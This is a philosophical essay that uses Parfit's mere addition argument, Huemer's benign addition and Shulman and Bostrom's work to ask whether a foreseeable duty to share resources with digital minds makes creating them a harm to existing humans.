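# Whether the duty to share resources with digital minds makes creating them a harm to existing humans

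## Digital minds, their claims on resources, and the argument in two steps

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and has interests that count morally. Its life could go well or badly, and that would matter for its own sake, as it does with a person or a dog. It might be a faithful simulation of a human brain or an artificial intelligence (AI) with a quite different design. No one knows whether such minds will ever exist. If they do, they will need hardware and electricity, and humans will have to decide how much of the world's wealth they should have.

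An argument from population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about who will exist and how many, can be applied to digital minds in two steps. The first is that adding digital minds with good lives harms nobody. The second is that once they exist, humans ought to share resources with them. It seems to follow that existing humans, meaning the people alive when someone decides to create digital minds, may rightly end up much worse off than if nobody had created any. An obvious reply is that the sharing was foreseeable, so creating the minds was never harmless. How strong this reply is depends on what counts as a harm and on how much weight the interests of existing people carry against those of beings who do not exist yet.

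### Whether there are digital minds, and whether there will be

Writers define digital minds differently. Some count only systems with subjective experience. Others, as Lucius Caviola explained in PRISM's interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*, also include systems that lack consciousness but have robust agency or sophisticated, coherent preferences. The wider definition is enough for an argument about sharing resources, because the claim to a share rests on having interests, whatever gives rise to them.

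Most academics doubt that any present system qualifies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2020 survey in which 3.39% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, while 82.42% rejected it or leaned against it. Those answers are old for such a fast-changing technology. The paper also cites a more recent survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that a system with subjective experience already existed in 2024, but 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100.

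Those who doubt that AI systems are conscious give different reasons. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, a paper against legal personhood for AI, argue that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture, but they don't rule out consciousness in other designs. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, thinks consciousness is probably a property of living things rather than of computation. If he is right, better hardware will not make AI conscious. Berg (2025), in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, argues that nobody can still dismiss the possibility that the most advanced systems are conscious, which is a weaker claim than that they are. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), part of the difficulty is that experts also disagree about what consciousness depends on.

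People who study the matter are much more confident about the future. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people with a background in digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting or a related field for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). They used the narrow definition, a computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, and told participants to consider only systems whose welfare capacity (the capacity to benefit or suffer harm in a way that matters morally) was at least roughly that of a typical human. The median estimate was 90% for the probability that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% for the probability that anyone will ever create one. The median probability that one will be created was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

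Caviola and Saad asked participants to forecast growth on the assumption that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system and arrives by 2040. The median answer was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of one billion humans within five years of the first one, and of one trillion within ten. The averages were far longer, 89 and 498 years even without the people who answered "never", because a minority expected very slow growth. The assumption also tilts the answers toward fast growth. As one participant pointed out, if a digital mind exists by 2040, such minds are presumably easy to make, and whatever produced the first will soon produce more. Caviola and Saad also warn that their recruits probably overrepresent people who find digital minds likely or important.

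In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) used demand and the supply of chips to estimate how many AI systems will have certain outward traits, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and flexible intelligence. His estimate was possibly hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. He leaves open whether such systems feel anything, so these are estimates of how many candidates for moral concern there may be, not of how many would have a real claim on anyone.

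### Why their claims could be strong

Suppose that some digital minds do have claims on resources. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, list nine ways in which digital minds could get more well-being than humans from the same resources. The simplest is that software can be copied as fast as hardware becomes available, so population growth that would take humans centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime. Another is that digital minds can live on less, because they need no housing or food and don't suffer from weather or disease. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life, which would be a powerful reason to favour the digital minds in a shortage.

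Digital minds might also be more efficient in a stricter sense, turning the same resources into more well-being for themselves. Human pleasures fade with repetition, and evolution limited them to begin with, but an engineered mind might have neither limit. It might also run thousands of times faster than a brain and so fit many years of experience into one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is far more efficient than a human in this sense a *super-beneficiary*. The term replaces Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from every sacrifice others make that utilitarians seem bound to give it everything.

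These routes are not equally well supported. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique written for the research group Arb Research, observes that a billion digital minds could each be no better than a human at using resources, so large numbers alone do not make any of them a super-beneficiary. It also finds little evidence in the original paper that running a digital mind will be cheaper than keeping a human alive. The forecasters' median guess was that minds with more than 1,000 times human welfare capacity would account for only 7.5% of all digital welfare ten years after the first digital mind. But a being can be efficient without having an enormous capacity, and a large population can have a collective claim strong enough to strain a budget even if none of its members is efficient.

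Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with a basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. If digital minds multiply quickly and have as good a claim to the payment as humans do, an equal payment must shrink until no human can live on it. If the state instead aims at equal benefit per unit of money, most of it goes to the minds that are cheapest to keep. The Arb critique argues that fairness does not require equal payments, since states already give disabled people extra benefits, and humans could likewise receive more because they need more. This is a fair point about how to divide the money, but the total bill still rises with every new claimant. In a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman concluded that a universal safety net would require limits on AI reproduction.

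### A case with three outcomes

To make the argument easier to test, suppose there are 100 humans and someone could create 900 digital minds. Each life has a welfare level, a number for how well the whole life goes, and lives above zero are worth living.

| Outcome | Humans | Digital minds | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No creation | 100 at level 100 | none | 10,000 | 100 |
| Creation without transfer | 100 at level 100 | 900 at level 60 | 64,000 | 64 |
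| Creation with transfer | 100 at level 80 | 900 at level 80 | 80,000 | 80 |

The pattern comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who labelled outcomes of these three kinds A, A+ and B in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the second outcome, the digital minds live on resources that would otherwise have gone unused, so the humans notice no difference. In the third, the humans hand over part of what they have. Each human loses 20 points, 2,000 in total, and each digital mind gains 20, 18,000 in total.

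For each point of well-being the humans give up, the digital minds gain nine. Part of that ratio could come from digital minds needing fewer resources to live, and the rest from the same resources doing more for those who are worse off. Nobody in the case has superhuman well-being, and the digital minds start out with worse lives than the humans. Their claim rests on their large number, their lower well-being and the few resources needed to help them.

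### The two steps

With the case in hand, the argument goes as follows.

1. Creation without transfer is no worse than No creation.
2. Creation with transfer is better than Creation without transfer, and once the digital minds exist, humans have a duty to bring it about.
3. Therefore Creation with transfer is better than No creation, and the humans' loss of 20 points each is acceptable.

The first premise is supported by the fact that nobody seems to have a complaint. The same 100 humans have the same good lives, and 900 others who would not otherwise have existed have lives worth living. Parfit calls such a change *mere addition*, which requires, among other things, that the extra people affect no one else. The premise is deliberately weak. A person can accept it while thinking that new happy lives do not make the world better, as long as they also think such lives do not make it worse.

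The second premise draws on a wider range of moral views. Utilitarians and egalitarians can both accept it, because the transfer raises total welfare by 16,000, removes the inequality, and gives the gains to those who had least. The resulting *duty to transfer* requires humans to move resources to the digital minds, but it arises only once those minds exist.

The argument relies on two assumptions that seem innocuous. The first is transitivity, which links the premises to the conclusion. It holds that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is no worse than a third, then the first is better than the third. The other assumption is needed to draw a conclusion about how people should act. It holds that a permissible act followed by a required one is a permissible course of action.

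Anyone who simply wants the largest total doesn't need the two-step argument, because they can compare 80,000 with 10,000 directly. The argument is for people who resist that comparison, perhaps because they think that creating others cannot make up for a loss to actual people. It leads them to the same conclusion through two changes they find hard to refuse.

The two steps can be repeated. Starting from 1,000 beings at level 80, the first step adds 9,000 more digital minds at level 50, and the second equalizes everyone at 65. Each step again looks acceptable for the same reasons, but the original humans have now gone from 100 to 65. Further rounds would take them lower.

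Both premises can be disputed. The first assumes that the digital minds have good lives, so the argument fails if their lives are miserable. Caviola and Saad's participants leaned only slightly towards expecting digital welfare to be positive on balance, and a fifth of them expected it to be negative.

The second premise faces stronger opposition. Shulman and Bostrom note that many non-utilitarian theories treat giving away one's own possessions as admirable but optional, and forbid redistributing other people's. Some philosophers also hold that a community may favour its own members. Shulman and Bostrom urge caution about this view because people have often used similar reasoning to excuse oppressing other humans and abusing animals.

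But suppose that the digital minds do have good lives and that humans would have a duty to transfer resources to them. Granting the second step is the only way to test the first on its own. The reply to the argument also requires it, because if humans could permissibly keep their resources after creating digital minds, they would foresee no such duty and would have no reason on that account to refrain from creating any.

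### The reply: a reason not to create

Shulman and Bostrom discuss whether to create super-beneficiaries separately from how to treat them once they exist. They suggest that one might have reason not to create such beings at all, because once they exist "they would have a dominant claim to scarce resources", and humans would have to hand over a great deal, potentially everything. Shulman and Bostrom credit an earlier argument of this kind to Nicholas Agar, who was writing about enhanced "posthumans". Caviola and Saad report a similar idea from some of the 2025 forecasters, who thought digital minds might never exist because people might decide against creating them to avoid incurring obligations to them.

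Shulman and Bostrom suggest that one might support this reason with a *person-affecting* principle, under which the moral weight of well-being depends on whether it is better or worse for particular people, often those who already exist. They quote Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". If duties are owed only to existing people, nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries, and there is a duty not to create them if doing so would harm existing people. Shulman and Bostrom do not endorse the strict form of this principle, which they expect most people to reject, but they think weaker versions may have wider appeal.

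The dispute is about the second condition, that creation would harm existing people. In the running case, someone might conclude that adding the digital minds is harmless because the humans are at 100 in both No creation and Creation without transfer. The reply would be that if the duty to transfer arises as soon as the digital minds exist, and the humans will do their duty, then creating the digital minds leads to Creation with transfer. Each human would then be at 80, compared with 100 under No creation.

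A defender of the first step can answer that the act of creation takes nothing from anyone. The humans lose the 20 points later, when they hand them over because justice requires it. If they refused, they would stay at 100 but would be acting wrongly. It is not obvious that coming under an obligation harms a person, or that the loss from meeting a just claim counts against whoever created the claimant. This leaves open whether the foreseen duty makes the first step a harm to existing humans and, if it does, what follows for the argument that they may rightly end up worse off.

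## Mere addition and addition with side effects

The two-step argument starts from the claim that Creation without transfer is no worse than No creation, because the digital minds are a mere addition to the humans. Parfit defined mere addition in *Reasons and Persons*, in a passage that Grover quotes in *Mere addition and the best of all possible worlds*. It occurs when one of two outcomes contains extra people who meet three conditions.

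1. Their lives are worth living.
2. They affect no one else.
3. Their existence involves no social injustice.

It helps to give the conditions names: good-life, no-effect and no-injustice.

The good-life condition excludes miserable beings. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) imagined extra people whose torturers stop them from killing themselves, and assumed everyone would think it better if those people had never existed. He used the case to show that outcomes with different numbers of people can be compared. Anyone who can judge that adding these people makes things worse can also ask whether adding happier people does.

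The no-effect condition excludes benefits as well as harms. Digital minds that design a drug for humans are not a mere addition, even if every human welcomes the drug. But a change in someone's rank does not count as an effect. Parfit argued in *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012) that it is not bad for someone in Europe if people in America he knows nothing about are better off than he is.

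The no-injustice condition excludes, for example, a population of slaves whose lives are hard but still worth living. It allows inequality, such as the gap between humans at 100 and digital minds at 60, as long as the inequality doesn't result from anyone's wrongdoing.

The definition compares two whole outcomes, not the moments before and after a birth. Huemer (2008) makes the same point about his own principle in *In Defence of Repugnance*, where "adding" people means imagining a second world just like the first but with more people in it. A transfer made ten years after the digital minds start running therefore belongs to the same outcome as their creation. If the humans end up at 80, this is not mere addition, even though the newcomers did not make them worse off for the first ten years.

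### The uncrossed ocean

To give an example in which the extra people clearly meet all three conditions, Parfit imagined a time before anyone had crossed the Atlantic. In the outcome he called A+, one group lives in Europe, Asia and Africa, and a worse-off group lives in the Americas. In A, the Americas are empty, perhaps because the Bering Strait opened before anyone could walk across.

The ocean prevents the two groups from trading, fighting, competing for land or infecting one another, so the Americans have no effect on anyone in the Old World. Since nobody there could have helped the Americans, nobody is to blame for their being worse off.

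The claim about blame depends on a view of justice that Parfit (1995) set out in *Equality or Priority?* using a similar example. *Telic* egalitarians think that inequality is bad in itself, wherever it occurs. *Deontic* egalitarians object to it only when it involves wrongdoing, so they see no injustice in an inequality that nobody can do anything about. Parfit imagined two populations unaware of each other, one at level 100 and the other at 200, and compared this with a state in which everyone is at 140. A telic egalitarian can prefer the equal state even though its average is ten points lower, but a deontic egalitarian cannot prefer it on grounds of equality, because nobody produced the gap or kept it in place.

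Because an ocean separates the two groups, the inequality in A+ involves no injustice. But a telic egalitarian, who thinks inequality is bad in itself, may still think A+ is worse than A. Parfit replied that this person must believe it would have been better if the Americans had never lived, although their lives were good and hurt nobody. He reasonably found that very hard to believe.

The ocean complicates the second step. Parfit imagined that a change in the environment makes the two groups equal while they are still apart, without anyone sending goods across, and that someone crosses only afterwards. The philosopher Robert Adams objected to this sequence. Grover reports that Adams thinks the isolation makes A+ seem no worse than A, and that Parfit then drops the isolation on the way to B. Without it, Adams believes, adding people who are worse off than everyone already there makes the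 outcome worse. He concludes that nobody should compare outcomes without asking how they would come about.

The case of digital minds doesn't require such a strong conclusion. Someone can think it makes sense to rank outcomes and still notice that existing people can't share resources with the extra people in the first step but can by the end of the second.

Two groups can also be isolated from each other while a third party can still affect both. Rendall, in *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, retells the story with someone in charge of both continents. This person can populate the second continent without people on the first knowing, and can later lower well-being on one to raise it by more on the other. There is no such outsider with digital minds, because whoever decides to create them is one of the existing humans, and humans hold the resources that might go to them.

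### Deafness in place of distance

Parfit offered another version of the argument in which both groups live in one society. Some of its members are worse off because they are incurably deaf. They have good lives, their existence is bad for no one, and nobody else would have lived in their place. Hardly anyone would think it better if they had never existed.

The lack of a cure replaces the ocean as the reason nobody wrongs the deaf people by leaving them worse off. Parfit simply stipulates that they affect no one else. This assumption is less secure than it was when an ocean separated the groups, since people in one society share schools, roads and a treasury.

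Next he supposes that a cure becomes available, and that providing it would burden the hearing people less than it would benefit the deaf people. It is hard to deny that the cure would make things better. But its availability also changes how the deaf people's existence affects everyone else. If the hearing people provide the cure, they are worse off than they would have been in a society without deaf members, and if they refuse, the deaf people's disadvantage is no longer just bad luck.

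An example from *Acts and Outcomes* (Parfit 1996), used there for a different purpose, shows that whether it is wrong to create someone can depend on whether a remedy is available. A woman can either have a child with a mild disability or have no child, and both choices seem permissible. If she could also have the same child without the disability, it would be wrong to have the child with the disability, although she could still permissibly have no child. The disabled child's life would be exactly as good as in the first case, and the only difference is that its mother could have spared it the disability.

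A digital mind at level 60 is in a similar position. Its creator has done nothing wrong by making it as it is if nobody could have given it a better life, but must justify that choice if level 80 was available.

### Benign addition

Huemer replaced mere addition with what he called *benign addition*, in which people with good lives are added and everyone already there benefits. He used it in an example with three worlds to argue that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people, a conclusion most philosophers find repugnant.

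| World | Original 1 million people | Another 99 million people | Total welfare (millions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | none | 100 | 100 |
| A+ | 101 | 1 | 200 | 2 |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 300 | 3 |

According to Huemer, A+ is better than A because the original people gain a point each and the others have lives worth living, if only just. Z is better than A+ because the same 100 million people have higher total and average welfare, distributed equally. If "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A, even though the welfare of the original million has fallen from 100 to 3.

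The step from A to A+ is harder to refuse here than with mere addition. Someone who cares only about people who exist either way has no reason to welcome a mere addition, since it doesn't benefit those people. But they have a reason to prefer Huemer's A+, which makes each of those people a point better off. Huemer supports the step with a principle he calls Modal Pareto, on which one world is better than another if every being who would exist in either would rationally prefer it out of self-interest. The 99 million would rather live at level 1 than not live at all. Some philosophers refuse to count that preference because it belongs to people who might never exist, but the principle still supports A+ without it, since the original million also prefer A+.

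Benign addition also makes the argument more rigorous, because both of Huemer's comparisons use "better than", whereas Parfit claimed only that A+ is not worse than A. "Not worse than" is weaker than "at least as good as", because two outcomes can be so different that neither is better and yet they are not equally good. Grover explains that "better than" would carry through a series of comparisons, but "not worse than" may not.

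In the *variant with gains*, the digital minds' work benefits the humans, so each human has a welfare of 105 in Creation without transfer instead of 100. Total welfare is 64,500, and if nothing further happened, every human would be glad that the digital minds were created. Moving from there to Creation with transfer lowers each human's welfare by 25 points, to 20 below what it would have been under No creation.

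A pure thought experiment does not have to explain why an addition makes the existing people better off. Parfit's 1986 example of a benign addition is set in a future in which humans have settled thousands of planets. He compares this with a smaller population on two planets. In the larger population, both of the original groups are better off, at level 105, and a great many further groups are at 45. Parfit still specified that the difficulties of travel prevent the better-off from helping the rest. Digital minds whose work benefits humans would seldom be so far away. A server that can deliver work can usually also receive electricity or spare parts, so digital minds that make humans better off tend to be within reach of their help.

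Huemer's principles rank worlds only "with respect to utility", and he assumes that the worlds are alike in justice, freedom, knowledge and virtue. He therefore does not need to say whether the gap between 101 and 1 is unjust, and his definition of benign addition has no counterpart to Parfit's no-injustice condition.

### Three kinds of side effect

Digital minds on Earth could make humans worse off by using up resources, competing for work, or creating new moral claims.

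Chips, electricity and land are limited, and those a digital mind uses are not available for anything else. If supply cannot keep up with demand, humans pay more or go without.

Competition for work could be more damaging. Shulman and Bostrom describe what might happen if companies kept producing digital minds until a mind's wages only just covered the cost of running it. As natural resources became scarce, wages would fall towards what it costs to run a machine, and humans might not be able to live on that. Some people would gain, such as the owners of the hardware and anyone who buys what the minds produce. But an addition is benign only if all the original people gain. If cheap digital labour made most humans richer and ruined the rest, the average might still rise to 105, but the addition would be neither mere nor benign.

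Once created, digital minds might have a moral claim to state aid, a share of natural resources, or a vote. If there were enough of them, their votes would give them control over taxes and property law. Shulman and Bostrom observe that strong claims like these would reduce what humans could defensibly claim, even if nobody violated anyone's rights.

The case of completely selfish humans separates new claims from the other two. These humans still lose when digital minds use up their electricity or undercut their wages. But if the minds only add a moral claim, selfish humans ignore it and lose nothing. A moral claim leaves them worse off only if they honour it or someone enforces it.

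On Huemer's explanation of Parfit's term, mere addition leaves the welfare of the original people unchanged, so a new claim that goes unmet does not affect them in the relevant sense. One could object that a person with a debt is in a worse position than a person without one, even before any money changes hands. But a debt that nobody ever pays or collects takes nothing from the debtor. Reading "affect" this narrowly also fits Parfit's definition better. If a claim to better treatment already counted as an effect on others, any injustice to the extra people would break the no-effect condition, and Parfit would have had little reason to list injustice separately.

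Once the humans meet the claim, their welfare falls, and on either reading the digital minds have affected them. This holds even if the humans chose to meet the claim, because the no-effect condition concerns whether the extra people make a difference to others, regardless of who is responsible for it. Similarly, someone who ruins a coat by jumping into a river to save a stranger has lost the coat because the stranger was there, even though the jump was voluntary. Whether such a difference is a harm is a separate question.

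### Four cases

The definition can be tested by keeping the 900 digital minds at level 60 and changing only their surroundings.

Suppose first that the digital minds run on a sealed server with its own power source, built from scrap that nobody wanted. The server is travelling out of the solar system, and no cargo or signal can catch up with it. This is the closest case to Parfit's ocean, because the minds have good lives and affect no one, and nobody can help them after the launch.

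Before the launch, the builders decided how much power and memory to put on board, whereas nobody in Europe decided what the Americans would have to live on. Parfit reports David Gauthier's view that the unequal gifts of nature are not unjust, but that if someone were handing out those gifts, the shares should perhaps be equal as far as possible. The builder of a mind does hand them out. If a larger power source would have raised the minds to 80, the builders chose the inequality. The sealed server is a clear case of mere addition only if 60 was the best anyone could do for the minds on board, both at the design stage and afterwards.

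The second case is the same except that a supply ship can reach the server. The minds still use nothing that humans want and do no work that humans could do. As long as no ship sets out, human welfare stays at 100. But the humans could now raise 900 lives from 60 to 80 by giving up 20 points each. The only possible side effect is a new moral claim. If the humans honour it, they end up at 80, and if they don't, they have to justify leaving the minds at 60.

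If the digital minds share a power grid with humans and demand exceeds supply, humans lose electricity or pay more for it. The no-effect condition then fails, whatever anyone thinks about justice. A defender of the two-step argument can restore the condition by supposing that the minds run only on surplus power that would otherwise go to waste. But this raises the same question as the supply ship, because the people who run the grid can send the minds more power.

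Finally, suppose that the law gives every being with moral status a basic income. Unlike in the supply ship case, nobody has to feel generous, because the state collects the money and pays it out. With 1,000 claimants instead of 100, an equal payment falls to a tenth of what it was. The legislature could protect the humans by excluding digital minds, but it could not then describe the inequality as natural, because the exclusion would be an institution's choice. Parfit quotes John Rawls's remark that natural facts are neither just nor unjust, and that what is just or unjust is the way institutions deal with them.

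### Share or refuse

In three of the four cases, the humans can choose whether to share with the digital minds. If they share, they are worse off than they would have been without the minds, so the no-effect condition fails. If they refuse, the minds stay at 60 because the humans prefer to keep what they have. This is arguably unjust, and if it is, the no-injustice condition fails. The digital minds are then not a mere addition, whether or not the humans share.

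Rendall describes a similar choice in his story of the two continents. Once the worse-off people exist, he writes, "we face a dilemma": redistribution produces a world no better than the original one, and yet "how could we decently refuse?" He concludes that "better than" may not be transitive when outcomes differ in who exists. For digital minds, a less drastic conclusion is that the two steps rest on different assumptions. The first assumes that nobody can share, or at least that nobody does wrong by not sharing, while the second assumes that humans can share and ought to.

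The word "arguably" matters here, because not every theory of justice condemns the refusal. But a defender of the two-step argument can't easily object on that ground, since someone who believes in the duty to transfer can't easily say that there is nothing wrong with ignoring it.

The dilemma undermines the label "mere addition", but the ranking of outcomes may still hold. In *Acts and Outcomes*, Parfit withdrew an earlier claim that the origin of the inequality in A+ could make it more or less bad. If he was right to withdraw it, a gap between 100 and 60 is equally bad whether it results from an ocean between the groups or from selfishness. Creation without transfer might then be no worse an *outcome* than No creation, even if the humans in it behave badly. (Parfit also answered the complaint that the extra people eventually leave the original ones worse off, by restating his argument so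 that neither group was there first.) Someone who wants only to rank outcomes may therefore not care whether the addition was mere. But the two-step argument ends with a claim about what existing humans may rightly lose, and its appeal to them was that the first step would leave them no worse off and wrong nobody. Where sharing is possible, it seems that only one of those assurances can hold.

### Ways out

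One way to escape the dilemma is to suppose that sharing is impossible, as with the sealed server. This makes it a mere addition, but nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the humans have no duty to transfer anything and keep their 100 points. A later discovery might put the server within reach, much as ships eventually crossed the Atlantic. If nobody could have foreseen this, the creators are not at fault. But the reply to the two-step argument concerns duties that people can foresee, so it does not cover a duty that arises from an unforeseeable discovery.

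Another way to avoid the problem is to accept that humans could share but deny that refusing would be unjust. Parfit describes several views that would allow this. On some, people who cooperate owe one another fair shares of what they produce and owe nothing to anyone else. On others, justice covers only members of the same community. Both kinds of view would exclude minds on a distant server, but those based on cooperation would include minds whose work benefits humans, because these minds help produce the goods. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that a digital mind that works as someone's adviser or assistant may have closer social ties to that person than a human stranger on the other side of the globe does.

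These views also weaken the second step. If the digital minds have no claim in justice, the duty to transfer needs another basis, most obviously beneficence, the duty to do good for others when one can. Refusing to transfer would then be wrong but not unjust, so the no-injustice condition would hold. But the addition is mere only while the humans neglect this duty. When they fulfil it, they drop to 80 and the no-effect condition fails, as it did when the duty was one of justice.

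The remaining possibility is that the digital minds need nothing. On theories that equate well-being with getting what one wants, a mind could have wants that are very easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom's examples are a preference that at least fourteen stars exist and a preference that someone press a certain red button at least once. Nobody would have to give up anything to make such a mind as well off as it could be.

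Relying on this too widely would be a mistake. Some theories of well-being exclude preferences that seem pointless, and on theories that equate well-being with pleasure or achievement, a satisfied wish about stars may be worth very little. Even a contented mind needs hardware to keep existing. Shulman and Bostrom expect that owners may often delete old minds to make room for newer versions, and they think a mind that could have lived for a long time but faces early deletion might have an especially strong claim to resources. So a mind can need nothing only if it has no use for a longer life.

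Suppose that all this is true of the 900 digital minds, and that no amount of help could raise them above 60. The dilemma disappears, because sharing would not help them. Equality would require each human to give up 40 points for nobody's benefit, and deontic egalitarians, at least, have no reason to want that. But Creation with transfer, in which the minds reach 80, is now impossible, so the second step cannot be taken.

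Benign addition, which allows the newcomers to affect others, avoids the trouble unless the duty to transfer requires the humans to give up more than the digital minds brought them. In the variant with gains, the humans stay at 105 only if they keep everything, which leaves the 900 minds who helped produce those gains at 60. Under Creation with transfer, the humans fall to 80. If they instead gave away only what they had gained, they would return to 100 and the minds would rise somewhat above 60, so nobody would be worse off than under No creation.

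## How a new duty can harm the people who must fulfil it

A leading account of harm also compares people's lives with how they would otherwise have gone. On this *counterfactual comparative account*, an act harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Hanna's more exact version, in *Harm*, is that an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur than she is as a result of it. The closest possible world differs from the actual world only as much as it must for the event not to happen.

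If humans transfer resources to the digital minds after they are created, each human ends up at 80 instead of 100, so on this account creating the minds harms every human by 20 points. But if the humans keep their resources, creating the minds harms nobody. Whether the same act by the creator is harmful therefore depends on what other people do afterwards.

*A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh 2022) discusses two other accounts of harm. On a *temporal* account, people suffer harm when they become worse off than they were before. The transfer might then not harm humans in a fast-growing economy, since their lives could keep improving, only more slowly. On a *non-comparative* account, harm consists in being badly off. A life at 80 is good, so the humans would again suffer no harm. This seems wrong, because a thief who takes a fifth of a rich family's money harms them even if they still live well.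 The counterfactual account also fits the dispute best, because the reply to the two-step argument compares human lives with and without digital minds.

### From creation to loss

The loss comes about in five stages.

1. Someone creates 900 digital minds with good lives.
2. The minds have a claim to some of the world's resources.
3. Humans, who hold those resources and can send them, have a duty to do so.
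4. Humans hand the resources over, or the state taxes them and does it on their behalf.
5. Each human's welfare falls from 100 to 80.

The first three stages are nearly inseparable. If the second premise of the two-step argument is true, the claim and the duty exist once the minds are running and help can reach them. A creator who accepts that premise can be about as sure that the duty exists as that the minds do.

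The fourth stage is much less certain, because people often neglect their duties. If complying means giving up 20 points each, and there is an even chance that the humans will comply, the expected loss is 10 points each. If 60 comply and 40 don't, creation harms only the 60 conscientious humans. A tax would spread the loss more evenly, but the loss would then depend on what a legislature decides.

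On the counterfactual account, the act of creation, the tax and the payment are all harmful, since each human would be at 100 if any one of them had not occurred. One might object that the tax or the payment is the real cause of the loss, and that the act of creation is too far back to blame, but the account counts all three. Yet each human loses only 20 points in total, while three separate harms of 20 points would add up to 60. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) mentions the problem that the account seems to find many harms where there is only one as one of five serious objections in the literature.

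The objection has little force here as long as nobody adds the harms together. Northcott, in *Harm and Causation*, analyses harm as being caused to be worse off, and holds that claims of harm always involve a contrast. Creating the minds, rather than not creating them, leaves a human at 80 instead of 100, and so does paying the tax, rather than somehow escaping it. Both statements can be true, so a creator can't disprove one by pointing to the other.

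### The child in the pond

A stranger throws a child into a pond as a woman is walking past. She wades in and saves the child, ruining her coat. The stranger points out that he never touched the coat, and that she chose to go in when she could have walked on.

The same defence would be a poor one for the creator of digital minds, even if the humans who share with them also act freely. The woman would still have a dry coat if the stranger had left the child alone, and her only choice was between losing the coat and letting the child drown. Someone who leaves a person with no decent way to avoid a loss can't dismiss that loss as the person's own whim.

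An American court rejected a similar defence a century ago. A man fell from a moving railway car whose doors the conductor had left open. After the car stopped, his cousin walked 445 feet along a trestle in the dark to look for him, and fell. The railway argued that the cousin had had time to think, and that his choice broke the causal link between its negligence and his injuries. Cardozo (1921), in *Wagner v. International Ry. Co*, wrote that "danger invites rescue" and that it makes no difference whether the rescuer acts on impulse or weighs the danger first. The court ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whether the railway had been negligent and whether the search had been reasonable. According to *The Rescue Doctrine*, most American courts now let rescuers recover damages.

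Creating a digital mind with a good life differs importantly from the railway case because it doesn't seem to wrong the mind. If the railway was negligent, it wronged the man who fell, and Cardozo treated the wrong to the rescuer as an extension of that wrong.

Lawsuits over unplanned children are a closer comparison, because the child has a good life and nobody has wronged it. In one Scottish case, which Lord Bingham recounted in the House of Lords' *Rees v Darlington Memorial Hospital NHS Trust* (2003), a couple sued for the cost of raising a healthy child born after allegedly negligent advice about the husband's vasectomy. The health authority was liable for the physical effects of pregnancy and childbirth, but not for the cost of bringing the child up, according to The Independent's law report, *McFarlane and another v Tayside Health Board* (1999). Australia's High Court later disagreed,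 ruling four to three that parents could recover such costs (Mason, *A Turn-Up Down Under*, 2004).

Lord Millett rejected the Scottish couple's claim because of the value of children, not because of the parents' free choice. He said that the law must treat the birth of a healthy baby as "a blessing, not a detriment", The Independent reported, though he admitted that the blessing was mixed. Auckland and Goold criticize setting such benefits against the financial cost, quoting another judge's remark that one can offset apples against apples, but not apples against pears. Whatever its merits for parents, Millett's reason is much weaker for taxpayers who support digital minds they will never meet, because they pay but get none of the joys of raising a child.

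### A complaint against whom?

A change to the pond case helps to separate being harmed from having a complaint. Suppose the child is already drowning far from shore, where nobody can save her. The stranger can only push her to within the woman's reach. The woman saves the child and again ruins her coat. On the counterfactual account, the stranger has harmed the woman just as much as before. But it would be odd for her to resent him, since the child would otherwise have died.

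Suppose the stranger owns a machine that makes new children. He presses a button, and a healthy child appears in the pond. The child will have a long and happy life if someone wades in at once, so the woman must save this child too. But she can ask the stranger why he pressed the button, and he can't reply that a child was in danger, because the child didn't exist until he pressed it.

Creating digital minds is more like using this machine than like pushing a drowning child towards the shore. But the comparison exaggerates the urgency, because a digital mind at level 60 has a good life even without help. Refusing to help it would therefore be less terrible than letting a child drown, and the duty to transfer resources to it is easier to dispute.

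The woman has no complaint against the child in any of these cases, because the child did nothing to her. A digital mind doesn't choose to exist either. So even if creating digital minds harms existing humans, that doesn't entitle them to leave the minds at 60. They would still owe the minds a share, and their complaint would be against the creator.

### Giving up what was never one's own

Some losses give nobody a reason to complain. Someone who unknowingly buys a stolen bicycle is worse off when the police trace it, but she has no grievance against the police. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (Douglas 2015) gives a similar example about competition. A student named Jane can't afford the latest textbook, which her classmates have, but she could catch up by taking a drug that improves her thinking. This would harm her classmates, who would compete less well against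 her. But their advantage is plausibly unfair, so it is not obvious that Jane has any reason to spare them this harm.

If justice requires humans to share resources with digital minds, perhaps those humans would be giving up only what they had no right to keep.

But the bicycle was already stolen when the police found it, and Jane was already at a disadvantage when she took the drug. In No creation, the humans have their 100 points and nobody else has a claim to them. Keeping all 100 points becomes unfair only because someone has added 900 claimants. The creator can't justify adding them by saying that it deprives the humans of an unfair advantage, since the humans had no such advantage until the claimants arrived.

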